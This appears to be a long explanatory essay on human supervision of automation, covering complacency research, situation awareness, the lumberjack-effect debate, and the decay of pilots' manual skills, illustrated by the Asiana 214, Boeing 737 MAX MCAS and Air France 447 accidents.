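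Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized research on complacency in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), arguing that a missed failure does not prove a supervisor was complacent. A supervisor with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, an investigator has to work out the optimal rate of checking and then show that the supervisor checked less often.

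This is a serious problem for the 1993 experiment. The researchers told participants to focus on the other two tasks but did not say how many missed faults would be as bad as a given error in tracking, so nobody can calculate the best way to divide attention. A separate experiment in the 1992 report has the same problem. People noticed 50 per cent of small irregularities in automated tracking, 40 per cent in automated gauge monitoring and 25 per cent in automated fuel management. The researchers called their supervision "adequate" for the first two tasks and less so for the third, but they had no optimal rate to compare these figures with.

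The objection does not fully explain away the 1993 result, though. Both groups had the same instructions, and the variable-reliability group caught far more faults with no significant loss in tracking. That suggests the constant-reliability group could have caught more with little downside, unless the extra checking was tiring in a way the experiment did not measure. Rational adjustment also cannot easily explain why people did not catch a larger share of the faults when the automation missed seven per block than when it missed two, since more failures should have made checking more worthwhile.

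*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation of this kind. In this model, the best rate of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied it to earlier results, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred higher penalties. This supports the charge of complacency, but the result depends on the penalties the model uses. In the invoice example, the best rate does depend on reliability, because the clerk saves money by leaving sound invoices alone. A model that penalised people for every gauge they left unwatched, even if the computer would have corrected the fault, could well make reliability irrelevant.

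All these calculations depend on knowing how often the system fails. The failure rate can change without warning, for example after a software update, and a supervisor who has sensibly cut back on checking is less likely to notice.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) offers a way to measure this weakness. It reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated system whose reliability fell by different amounts. Earlier work examined when people first reported a failure. The new analysis estimates how far reliability has to fall, within a given period of monitoring, for there to be a 50 per cent chance that someone reports a failure. If that threshold were 20 percentage points (an invented figure), an employer could not rely on inspectors to report a fall of 10 points, and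 would have to test the system another way, such as by feeding it screens with known scratches.

### When worse monitoring goes with a safer system

When an employer replaces a mediocre system with a better one, its supervisors may catch a smaller share of the failures but let fewer through. In a hypothetical example, the old system fails in 1 per cent of cases, and its supervisors detect 80 per cent of the failures. The new system fails in 0.1 per cent of cases, but the supervisors have become complacent and detect only 30 per cent of the failures.

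| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Detected failures | 800 | 30 |
| Undetected failures | 200 | 70 |
| Undetected failures as a share of all cases | 0.2% | 0.07% |

Monitoring has become much worse, but undetected failures have fallen by almost two-thirds. The new system would be safer on this measure even if nobody monitored it, because it fails in only 100 cases, whereas supervisors of the old system missed 200 failures. A study that reported only the fall in detection would give a misleading impression of the change.

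The result depends on how large the improvement is. If the new system failed in 0.5 per cent of cases and supervisors still caught only 30 per cent of the failures, 0.35 per cent of all cases would contain an undetected failure, which is worse than before. At that detection rate, the failure rate has to fall below about 0.29 per cent for the system and its supervisors together to be safer than before.

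The severity of the remaining failures also matters. If the new system has eliminated only the minor ones, the 70 that get through may do more damage on average than the earlier 200 did. Once the average damage is about 2.9 times as great, the total damage is as high as before. The organisation may also use the new system more. If it handles a million cases instead of 100,000, there will be 700 undetected failures, even though each case is safer.

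A system with a low average failure rate can still have many failures at once. A faulty update may cause it to get every case wrong for an afternoon, much as the automation in the 1993 experiment stopped working for the last twenty minutes. The harm then depends largely on how soon somebody notices. Supervisors who are used to catching 30 per cent of failures may become more alert, but the participants in that experiment did not fully recover. The supervisors must also do the work themselves, perhaps after months without practice.

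The supervisors in the table used to catch 800 failures in every 100,000 cases and now catch 30, which an employer could use as an argument for having fewer of them. If it keeps them and assumes that they still catch 80 per cent of failures, it will expect 20 undetected failures and get 70. It cannot count on the old level of vigilance after removing the conditions that produced it. It could reasonably decide to rely less on people, or pay for ways to keep them attentive.

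### Does complacency explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel rejected the concept of complacency altogether in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that it is a folk model, an everyday idea that seems scientific because experts use it. When investigators say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, and then define it as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, they have replaced one label with another without identifying a process that anyone could measure. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nothing could prove such an explanation wrong, and that people apply it too widely.

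The charge is fair for much of the older usage. NASA's incident reporting system, for example, defined complacency as a form of "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance. An investigator can see that a pilot failed to notice something, but has no obvious way to tell afterwards how satisfied the pilot was. Even according to the 1992 report, the term "remains poorly defined".

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They mainly defended those three concepts, which had faced the same criticism. They argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. A researcher could, for instance, measure how much people trust a system and how often they look at it before any failure occurs. If those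 who trusted it most looked as often and caught as many failures as the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

This answers the objection that the idea is untestable, but it does not justify the usual explanation of an accident, since investigators rarely know how often the crew looked at a display or how often they should have. The 1993 experiment is a partial test. Its prediction about constant and variable automation could have failed and did not, so the idea is more than a relabelling, but detection rates alone do not show where people were looking or why. Complacency, in the sense of checking less than the risk warrants, is best treated as a description of how someone monitored. The causes have to be found elsewhere, in the competing tasks, the steadiness of the automation and the lack of feedback about missed faults.

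Looking for those causes also makes it easier to find a remedy. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined nearly a thousand crashes for its investigations of Tesla's Autopilot. Kahn and colleagues report that it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. NHTSA also concluded that "Autopilot's design was not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement". A manufacturer can change a design, so this finding is more useful for finding a remedy than calling the drivers complacent. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended drivers from using Autopilot if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA opened a new investigation the following April that covered the update, so it was unclear whether the remedy had worked.

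In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended their criticism of twenty years earlier to the whole field of human factors, the study of how people work with technology. They argued that the field treats people as unreliable machine parts and tries to reduce the variation in what they do, when that variation often keeps a system working. If the same is true of monitoring, a pilot who looks away from a steady altimeter to deal with a fuel problem is showing the flexibility that the airline relies on when something unexpected happens. That is a good reason not to demand constant attention to every display, but it is a weaker defence of the driver answering emails, because doing so does not make the car any safer.

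## Losing track of the situation when the machine decides

A driver who looks up from his emails in time will see the car leaving its lane and know what to do. Other people who supervise automated systems watch the whole time and still lose track of the situation. Telling them to check more often would not help much, because they can already read every number on the display but cannot explain what the machine's actions are meant to achieve or predict what it will do next.

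Slides published by NASA on why people cope badly when automation fails distinguish between failing to notice that something is wrong and failing to understand what is wrong. The first is a loss of perception and the second is a loss of comprehension, which are the first two of Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. The slides place complacency under perception. A pilot may notice at once that the nose is dropping but not know which system is pushing it down.

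### Why attentive people fail to understand

According to the NASA slides, the loss of understanding comes partly from the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. A pilot who works out when to start a descent has to compare the altitude with the remaining distance, and will probably still have a rough idea of both a few minutes later. If the computer picks the point, the pilot can approve it without making that comparison, even while looking at the same display.

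Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI systems that advise people on decisions often automate the person's analysis when they were meant only to support it, so that the decision-maker risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less.

Displays can make this worse by leaving out what the automation is responding to. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) discusses MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. The original version trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It repeated this for as long as those conditions lasted.

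On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed, the sensor reported a steep angle from the start, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person who could see both facts would have concluded that the sensor was faulty. But the pilots' instruments did not show the sensor's reading. Showing it might not have saved them, because the same fault set off many other alarms, and the crews were busy diagnosing those when MCAS began to act.

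MCAS responded to a false reading as its designers had programmed it to. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface shows the crew about the automation, including in accidents and incidents where the automation performed as designed. That is a sensible priority for a designer, but it is less help to an airline whose aircraft already have poor displays and which has to teach its crews what those displays leave out.

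A third difficulty is the uncommanded mode changes that had surprised pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that complex conditions govern these changes. To predict the next one, a pilot has to know both the conditions and whether they are currently met, and even a pilot who knows the conditions perfectly may not know the latter.

Two automated systems can also act on conflicting information about the same flight. Before a Turkish Airlines 737 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, its autothrottle wrongly entered the mode used just before touchdown and so reduced power, while the autopilot was still flying the approach. The crew could see the autopilot doing roughly what they wanted, which may have made it harder to suspect the autothrottle.

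These mechanisms lead to mode errors. The person may act quickly and competently, and may have been paying attention a moment before.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in good weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. An instructor sat beside him, and a third pilot was observing. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. But the crew had set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the autopilot began to make it climb.

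The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb but also put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control the aircraft's speed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would still maintain the speed. In many other situations it would have, because the 777's autothrottle can engage by itself and add power when the aircraft gets too slow. That function does not work in HOLD mode. Pulling the levers to idle was therefore a mode error. It would have been a reasonable way to lose height if the autothrottle could have restored power later.

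At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach. A pilot who looked only at that number would have found it reassuring. To see the danger, he also had to consider the position of the thrust levers and realise that the speed would keep falling. In Endsley's terms, he needed comprehension and projection as well as perception.

At about 200 feet, the crew realized they were too low and too slow, but they did not begin to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

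The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. It also cited fatigue and the pilot's training in visual approaches as contributing factors.

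Poor monitoring contributed to the accident, as did the crew's misunderstanding of HOLD. The misunderstanding helps explain the poor monitoring, because a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to watch it. A correct understanding of HOLD would have given the crew a reason to check the speed more often, which could have revealed the error earlier.

### The 1995 experiment

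An accident has too many causes to show how much any one of them mattered. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tried to isolate the effect of handing decisions to a machine. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach the kind of decision a human expert would make. They varied how much control people kept over the decisions, measured their situation awareness, and then made the system fail so that people had to decide for themselves.

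Where automation had lowered people's awareness, they also took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency and a change in the feedback people received from the system. They concluded that the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people stopped working out the problem themselves and began following a solution they were given.

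A later reanalysis found a correlation of −0.84 between the degree of automation and situation awareness, on a scale where −1 means that awareness fell with every increase in automation. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance after the failure was the same. These figures measure how consistently awareness and performance fell as automation increased, not how many seconds people lost. The reanalysis found no significant relation between the degree of automation and how hard people felt they were working, which makes it less likely that people with more automation had simply found the task easier and relaxed.

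The experiment provides good evidence that keeping people involved in decisions protects their awareness. It provides weaker evidence about why the people who had been approving navigation decisions were slow after the system failed. They had not been practicing making those decisions throughout the session, as the other group had, and this could have slowed them even if both groups had known equally well where they were.

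Such results led researchers to recommend a medium degree of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) explains that many assumed this was the best choice because it would keep the person partly involved while still giving some of the benefit. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley herself and David Kaber tested several divisions of work between person and computer in a dynamic control task, and found *higher* awareness when the computer took over the decision-making. One possible explanation is that choosing between options uses up attention that people could otherwise spend watching the situation. If so, handing over decisions can both lower and raise awareness, and the net effect may depend on the task.

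### The lumberjack effect

By 2014 there were enough experiments to look for an overall pattern. Christopher Wickens had named the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), illustrate it with a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. While the system works, a more automated version should make the surgeon faster and more accurate, with less effort. If it fails or makes an error, a surgeon who had the more automated version should do worse than one who had a less automated version.

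Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this prediction in 2014 in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of these reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, first from least to most automated and then by how well people did. In the second ranking, they counted two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, from +1 for perfect agreement to −1 for opposite orders, and averaged the results across experiments.

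| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| How hard people felt they were working | 12 | −0.24 |

All four figures point in the predicted direction. The gain in routine performance is clear, but the evidence for the two losses is weaker. Five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown found that more automation made it worse. Of the eleven that measured awareness, five found a decline and two found an improvement. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. On the more common two-sided test, neither loss would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

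Of the four stages of automation, the loss grew most between analysing and deciding. In medicine, this is the step from a program that works out a diagnosis to one that also recommends a treatment. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this step, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people who choose actions themselves maintain the awareness they need when the automation stops. They advised leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a bad takeover would be serious. They no longer thought that "medium" automation was a safe general rule, because each step up seemed to add some risk.

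The boundary is the most useful result for system designers, but also one of the least secure. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on those two. The same three researchers conducted both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found that awareness fell as automation increased. The other experiment found no such effect on awareness, yet performance after the breakdown still got worse, so in that experiment, at least, something other than measured awareness may have been responsible.

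The meta-analysis also cannot cleanly separate people who failed to understand the situation from people who failed to look. It included direct tests of awareness, in which researchers ask people what is happening, but it also counted certain mistakes as signs of lost awareness, such as not responding to a critical event when the automation gave no alert. Some people who made that mistake may not have checked the display.

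The participants were mostly students, who took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three experiments used experts in a realistic simulation. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts were less affected, but three experiments could hardly have revealed such a difference unless it was very large.

### The challenge from the nuclear control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction on experienced operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computer system that guided them through the steps. In some tests, a relief valve failed to close, and the crew had to find the fault and deal with it.

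More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the fault. On the researchers' measure of situation awareness, the crews did better as automation increased, which is the opposite of the prediction. However, the crews reported more problems with being out of the loop in the more automated conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the crews' performance than to their reports, and concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

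In an article published before these data, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experiments of this kind could predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they thought that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not in degree. A student in a laboratory typically has a few tasks on one screen, whereas a control-room crew has years of training, written procedures, colleagues to consult and many independent indications of what the plant is doing. Any of these might make up for what the automation conceals.

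### The reply

Wickens and colleagues welcomed the use of professional crews but denied that the study was a proper test of the lumberjack effect. They argued that the effect concerns what happens when the automation people rely on fails or misleads them, such as when the computer suggests a wrong step or does not report the state of a valve. In the simulator, a valve failed while the computer system kept working. There is little reason to expect a more helpful system to make people worse at finding a fault somewhere else, and it might well make them better.

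They also objected to the measure of awareness, for which operators had to say which plant parameters were important in a given situation. A well-trained operator might answer correctly from general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and a crew needs to know whether it is open when something goes wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that the study did not measure routine performance. It could therefore show whether crews handled the fault worse with more automation, but it could not test the disputed trade-off, in which crews do better in normal operation but worse when a fault occurs. The study was also small, with eight crews in each condition. If crews differed a good deal from one another, a real decline in performance might not have been statistically significant.

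Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the crews' own reports too readily. This is partly fair, because experienced operators may sense that they are relying on the computer before it affects their results. But people can also feel less involved without becoming less able to cope, so the reports do not prove that the crews would have failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning held their position, replying that a result showing no effect is still informative and that they suspected the effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. They later pointed out that nobody has a sufficiently validated measure of awareness for process control, despite serious attempts to develop one. That answers the charge that they had neglected a better established method, but their test was still of what matters in a plant rather than what is happening there.

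Their suspicion about small effects could be right, but eight crews are too few to establish it. It would help to know how large a decline the data rule out. The study is a serious problem for the lumberjack model in control rooms if the data rule out delays longer than a few seconds, but designers can learn very little from it if a delay of several minutes is still possible.

### What counts as an automation failure

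The objection about the valve led to a broader argument. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly to test their models properly. They reviewed three aviation events that did not fit the narrow definition and proposed their own classification. An elementary failure is an isolated fault in the automation, such as a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the parts work together badly, as when a faulty sensor causes working software to do the wrong thing. A third category covers breakdowns between the person and the automation, including hidden modes.

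In one of the fifteen commentaries that accompanied the article, Van Paassen and colleagues took the operators' point of view. They wrote that operators will regard any fault that takes away the automation's help, or makes it behave wrongly, as a failure of the automation, even if the fault is in a sensor that engineers may say is not part of the automation proper. Slides from the National Academies (2021) are similarly inclusive. The kinds of automation failure they list include a stuck hydraulic valve and automation that does not perform as the person expects.

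This weakens the objection about the valve but does not remove it. Even on a broad definition, a fault in the tool a crew is relying on differs from a fault the crew is using the tool to find. The nuclear study examined the second kind. Its result should reassure a plant owner worried that computerised procedures make crews worse at handling a stuck valve, but not one worried about errors in the procedures themselves.

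The narrow definition also creates a problem for the other side. Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from automation that suddenly stopped working or gave wrong advice, and the autothrottle on flight 214 did neither. If only malfunctions count as failures, the model does not apply to that accident, or to many others in which the automation worked as designed and the crew misunderstood it. Counting every surprise as a failure would extend the model to these accidents but make it hard to test, because researchers would be using the person's confusion to identify the failures that are supposed to explain that confusion.

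Endsley renewed the criticism of the nuclear study in her commentary, and Skraaning and Jamieson defended the study in their reply, so the exchange did not settle the original question. They did reach some agreement that the failures in most experiments are too uniform to represent what operators face. A more direct test would use professional crews in the same simulator, with a computerised procedure that skips a step or shows an open valve as closed. The researchers would also have to measure routine performance and ask the crews about the valve's state while the procedure was running. Each crew should probably face only one such error, because people tend to become more alert after the first.

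## How pilots' skills fade without practice

A crew can notice and understand a problem and still be unable to correct it by hand. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands airport in fairly calm weather. The pilots chose to fly the approach by hand, using the flight director, a display that shows where to steer. They had not selected its approach mode, so it gave no cue to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high.

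The crew saw the mistake, switched off the flight director and continued on basic instruments. They had enough distance to recover, but the pilot could not hold a steady path. The aircraft lost too much speed and landed so nose-high that its tail hit the runway. British investigators judged that the pilot's inadequate manual flying was a significant factor in the accident.

The accident does not show that this pilot had ever flown better. To show that a skill has faded, researchers have to compare people with their earlier selves or with similar people who have practised more.

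### Which skills fade first

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from earlier studies in which people learned a task, stopped using it and took a test later. The average loss of skill was 0.95 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average). People lost almost nothing within a day, and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year.

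If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who has lost 1.4 standard deviations now scores below about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. This measures the loss against the spread of scores, not as a share of the skill, so a large loss can be small in practice if everyone finishes training at nearly the same level.

The losses also did not grow steadily. They averaged about 1.0 after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months, probably because researchers used different tasks at different intervals. The figure for more than a year is based on three results, and it is nearer 1.3 in the detailed breakdown. The analysis is good evidence that unused skills fade, but an airline cannot use it to predict how much skill its pilots will lose by a given month.

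Performance fell by 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks, which depend on strength and coordination, and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which depend on perception, problem solving and decisions. It fell about three times as much when researchers scored accuracy as when they scored speed.

Why mental skills fade faster than physical ones is unclear, since people can rehearse a mental task anywhere, which should preserve it. But Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed, so their result applies to people who neither performed the task nor rehearsed it mentally. A pilot whose mind is elsewhere while the autopilot is on misses some mental practice that would come from working out the next step of the flight.

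Repetition may also matter. A pilot makes many small corrections during one hand-flown approach but decides at most once whether to abandon it, so an hour of training gives far more practice in handling the aircraft than in making that decision. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Earlier reviews had found that people retained continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, better than fixed sequences, such as a preflight check. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also cognitive. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found more decay in fixed sequences than in continuous tasks, as the earlier reviews had. Like Arthur and colleagues, it also found that skills fade more on tasks that demand more thinking.

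A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), has since given better estimates of the rate, using 457 reports on procedures that involve movement. When people didn't use a skill, they lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

Airline pilots differ from the people in most of these studies. About 88 per cent of the results in the 1998 analysis came from laboratories, and the participants stopped using the skill altogether. Pilots have usually practised their skills for years and still use them for a few minutes at a time. Studies of pilots are needed to show whether those few minutes are enough to maintain the skills.

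### Recent practice and the hand-flown approach

Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline and published the work with three colleagues in a 2010 journal article. Each pilot flew a simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They had to slow down, follow the radio beams to the runway in a crosswind, and climb away when the cloud was too low for landing.

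An examiner rated the flying, and the simulator recorded the aircraft's path and the pilot's control movements. The control movements matter because two pilots can fly the same path with very different amounts of effort. Earlier in the research, pilots with more manual experience generally used less control input for the same accuracy.

The examiner judged a significant proportion of the pilots to be poor at manual flying. On the rating scale, "poor" meant tolerable and not necessarily dangerous, but not an example to others. Performance depended more on how much the pilots had recently flown by hand than on their manual experience over a whole career. Recent practice was measured by the number of longer manual approaches they reported from the previous month. Pilots with little recent practice were worse at holding the right airspeed, which matters because poor speed control contributes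 to many accidents that involve manual flying.

The pilots were volunteers who had all just completed their annual proficiency check in the same simulator. The check had probably made them less rusty, so the study may understate how badly an unpractised pilot would fly if they had to take over by hand without warning. A harder problem is that pilots can often choose whether to switch the autopilot off. Those who fly well by hand may do it more often because they enjoy it, in which case their skill would be causing them to practise more.

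A comparison of short-haul and long-haul crews is less open to this objection, since a pilot cannot change fleets from one flight to the next. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots selected at random by one European airline. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, reanalysed the same flights and described the four groups as follows.

| Group | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
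|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

At these rates, a long-haul first officer would make about 29 landings a year and a short-haul first officer about 190. The long-haul officer would get less landing practice despite flying twice as many hours.

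In the test, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind, light rain and low cloud. The pilots had to follow the radio beams as accurately as they could. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and a pilot's fleet was the best predictor of accuracy. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

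Age could also explain the difference, because captains are older than first officers and the long-haul pilots of each rank were older than their short-haul colleagues. But the long-haul group was not older in every comparison, since short-haul captains were on average almost seven years older than long-haul first officers. The type of aircraft is harder to rule out. Short-haul crews flew an Airbus A320 simulator, and long-haul crews flew a simulator of the larger A340. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues assumed that pilots could control them with similar precision, but they acknowledged that the aircraft might account for part of the difference.

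The second analysis also suggests that long-haul pilots may fly in a different style as well as less precisely. Some pilots correct every small error, which makes the path wavy but keeps it close to the ideal. Others fly a smooth path slightly to one side of it. On the descent path, 78 per cent of short-haul results showed the first style, compared with 57 per cent of long-haul results. A pilot who tolerates a small error may have the skill to remove it, so a reminder might help as much as practice. However, the pilots had all been told to be accurate, so the difference did not simply reflect what they thought the researchers wanted.

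Both studies compared different pilots at one point in time. Neither followed the same pilots as their practice increased or decreased, which would be the most direct way to see a skill fade.

### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Besides following the radio beams to a runway, a pilot flying manually without a flight management system has to keep track of the aircraft's position, remember what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. The classic study of forgetting among pilots, from 1971, found that after four months without flying they kept most of their control skills but lost much of their ability to do this mental work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who had never stopped flying but had left most of the work to automation.

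The study's participants were 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. All said their early training had included considerable practice at flying and navigating without automation. Only two still flew at least sometimes with both the autopilot and flight director off, and none practised navigating by radio beacons, the method that the flight management system has replaced.

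The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft. During the arrival, they had 48 speed targets as a group in each condition. They missed 4 by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, 11 when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7 when they flew without either. These differences were not statistically significant, although with 16 pilots only a large difference would have been significant. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned approach, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flown conditions.

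Navigation went much worse. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon, and the same number could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged by at least two nautical miles where they should have abandoned the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

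The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such faults. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 drifted from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, meaning the wings were close to losing lift. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose in response to the first warning, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

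Pilots who said their airline's regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the other pilots, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their mental skills if they use the time automation frees to think about something else instead of following what the automation is doing. This fits the idea that mental rehearsal preserves a skill. But pilots could also make more errors just because they are distracted during the test, and the correlations cannot distinguish this from a long-term loss of skill.

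The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so the conclusion that their mental skills had faded depends on their own reports that they were once well trained. The copilot in the simulator had also been told not to point out mistakes, which a real copilot would do. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is more convincing than either result alone, because the same people did well at one and badly at the other. It also matches earlier findings on pilots who had stopped flying altogether.

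Different measures probably explain why the two studies of hand-flown approaches seem to contradict the finding that control skills survive. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, whereas the other researchers measured small deviations from a radio beam. A long-haul pilot can be measurably less precise than a short-haul colleague and still stay within Casner's limits. If this explanation is right, lack of practice makes a pilot's handling rougher but seldom unsafe by itself, and it weakens thinking skills more.

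These pilots had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management system. Barely learned skills are much less likely to last, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who receive less initial training in basic control.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the accident as one that drew attention to poor manual flying caused by a lack of recent practice and training, but the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, gives a more complicated account.

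The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

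Lack of manual practice at high altitude was part of the explanation. An aircraft at that height needs gentle handling, and the BEA considered the pilot's control movements excessive. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Because they had never learned these skills, this part of the accident is better evidence of a gap in training than of skills fading through disuse.

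Surprise was a separate cause. The BEA concluded that the crew's shock when the autopilot disconnected played a major role in their first control movements and in their failure to work out what had happened. More hours of hand-flying would not necessarily have prepared them for this, because a pilot who switches the autopilot off deliberately is not surprised by the disconnection.

The indications in the cockpit were also confusing. Several warnings appeared at once, and the airspeed displays were unreliable for up to about a minute. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and when it came back it sometimes displayed commands to raise the nose. The BEA thought these commands might have made the pilot's actions seem right to him. No instrument directly showed the angle at which the wings met the air, which would have been the clearest sign of a stall.

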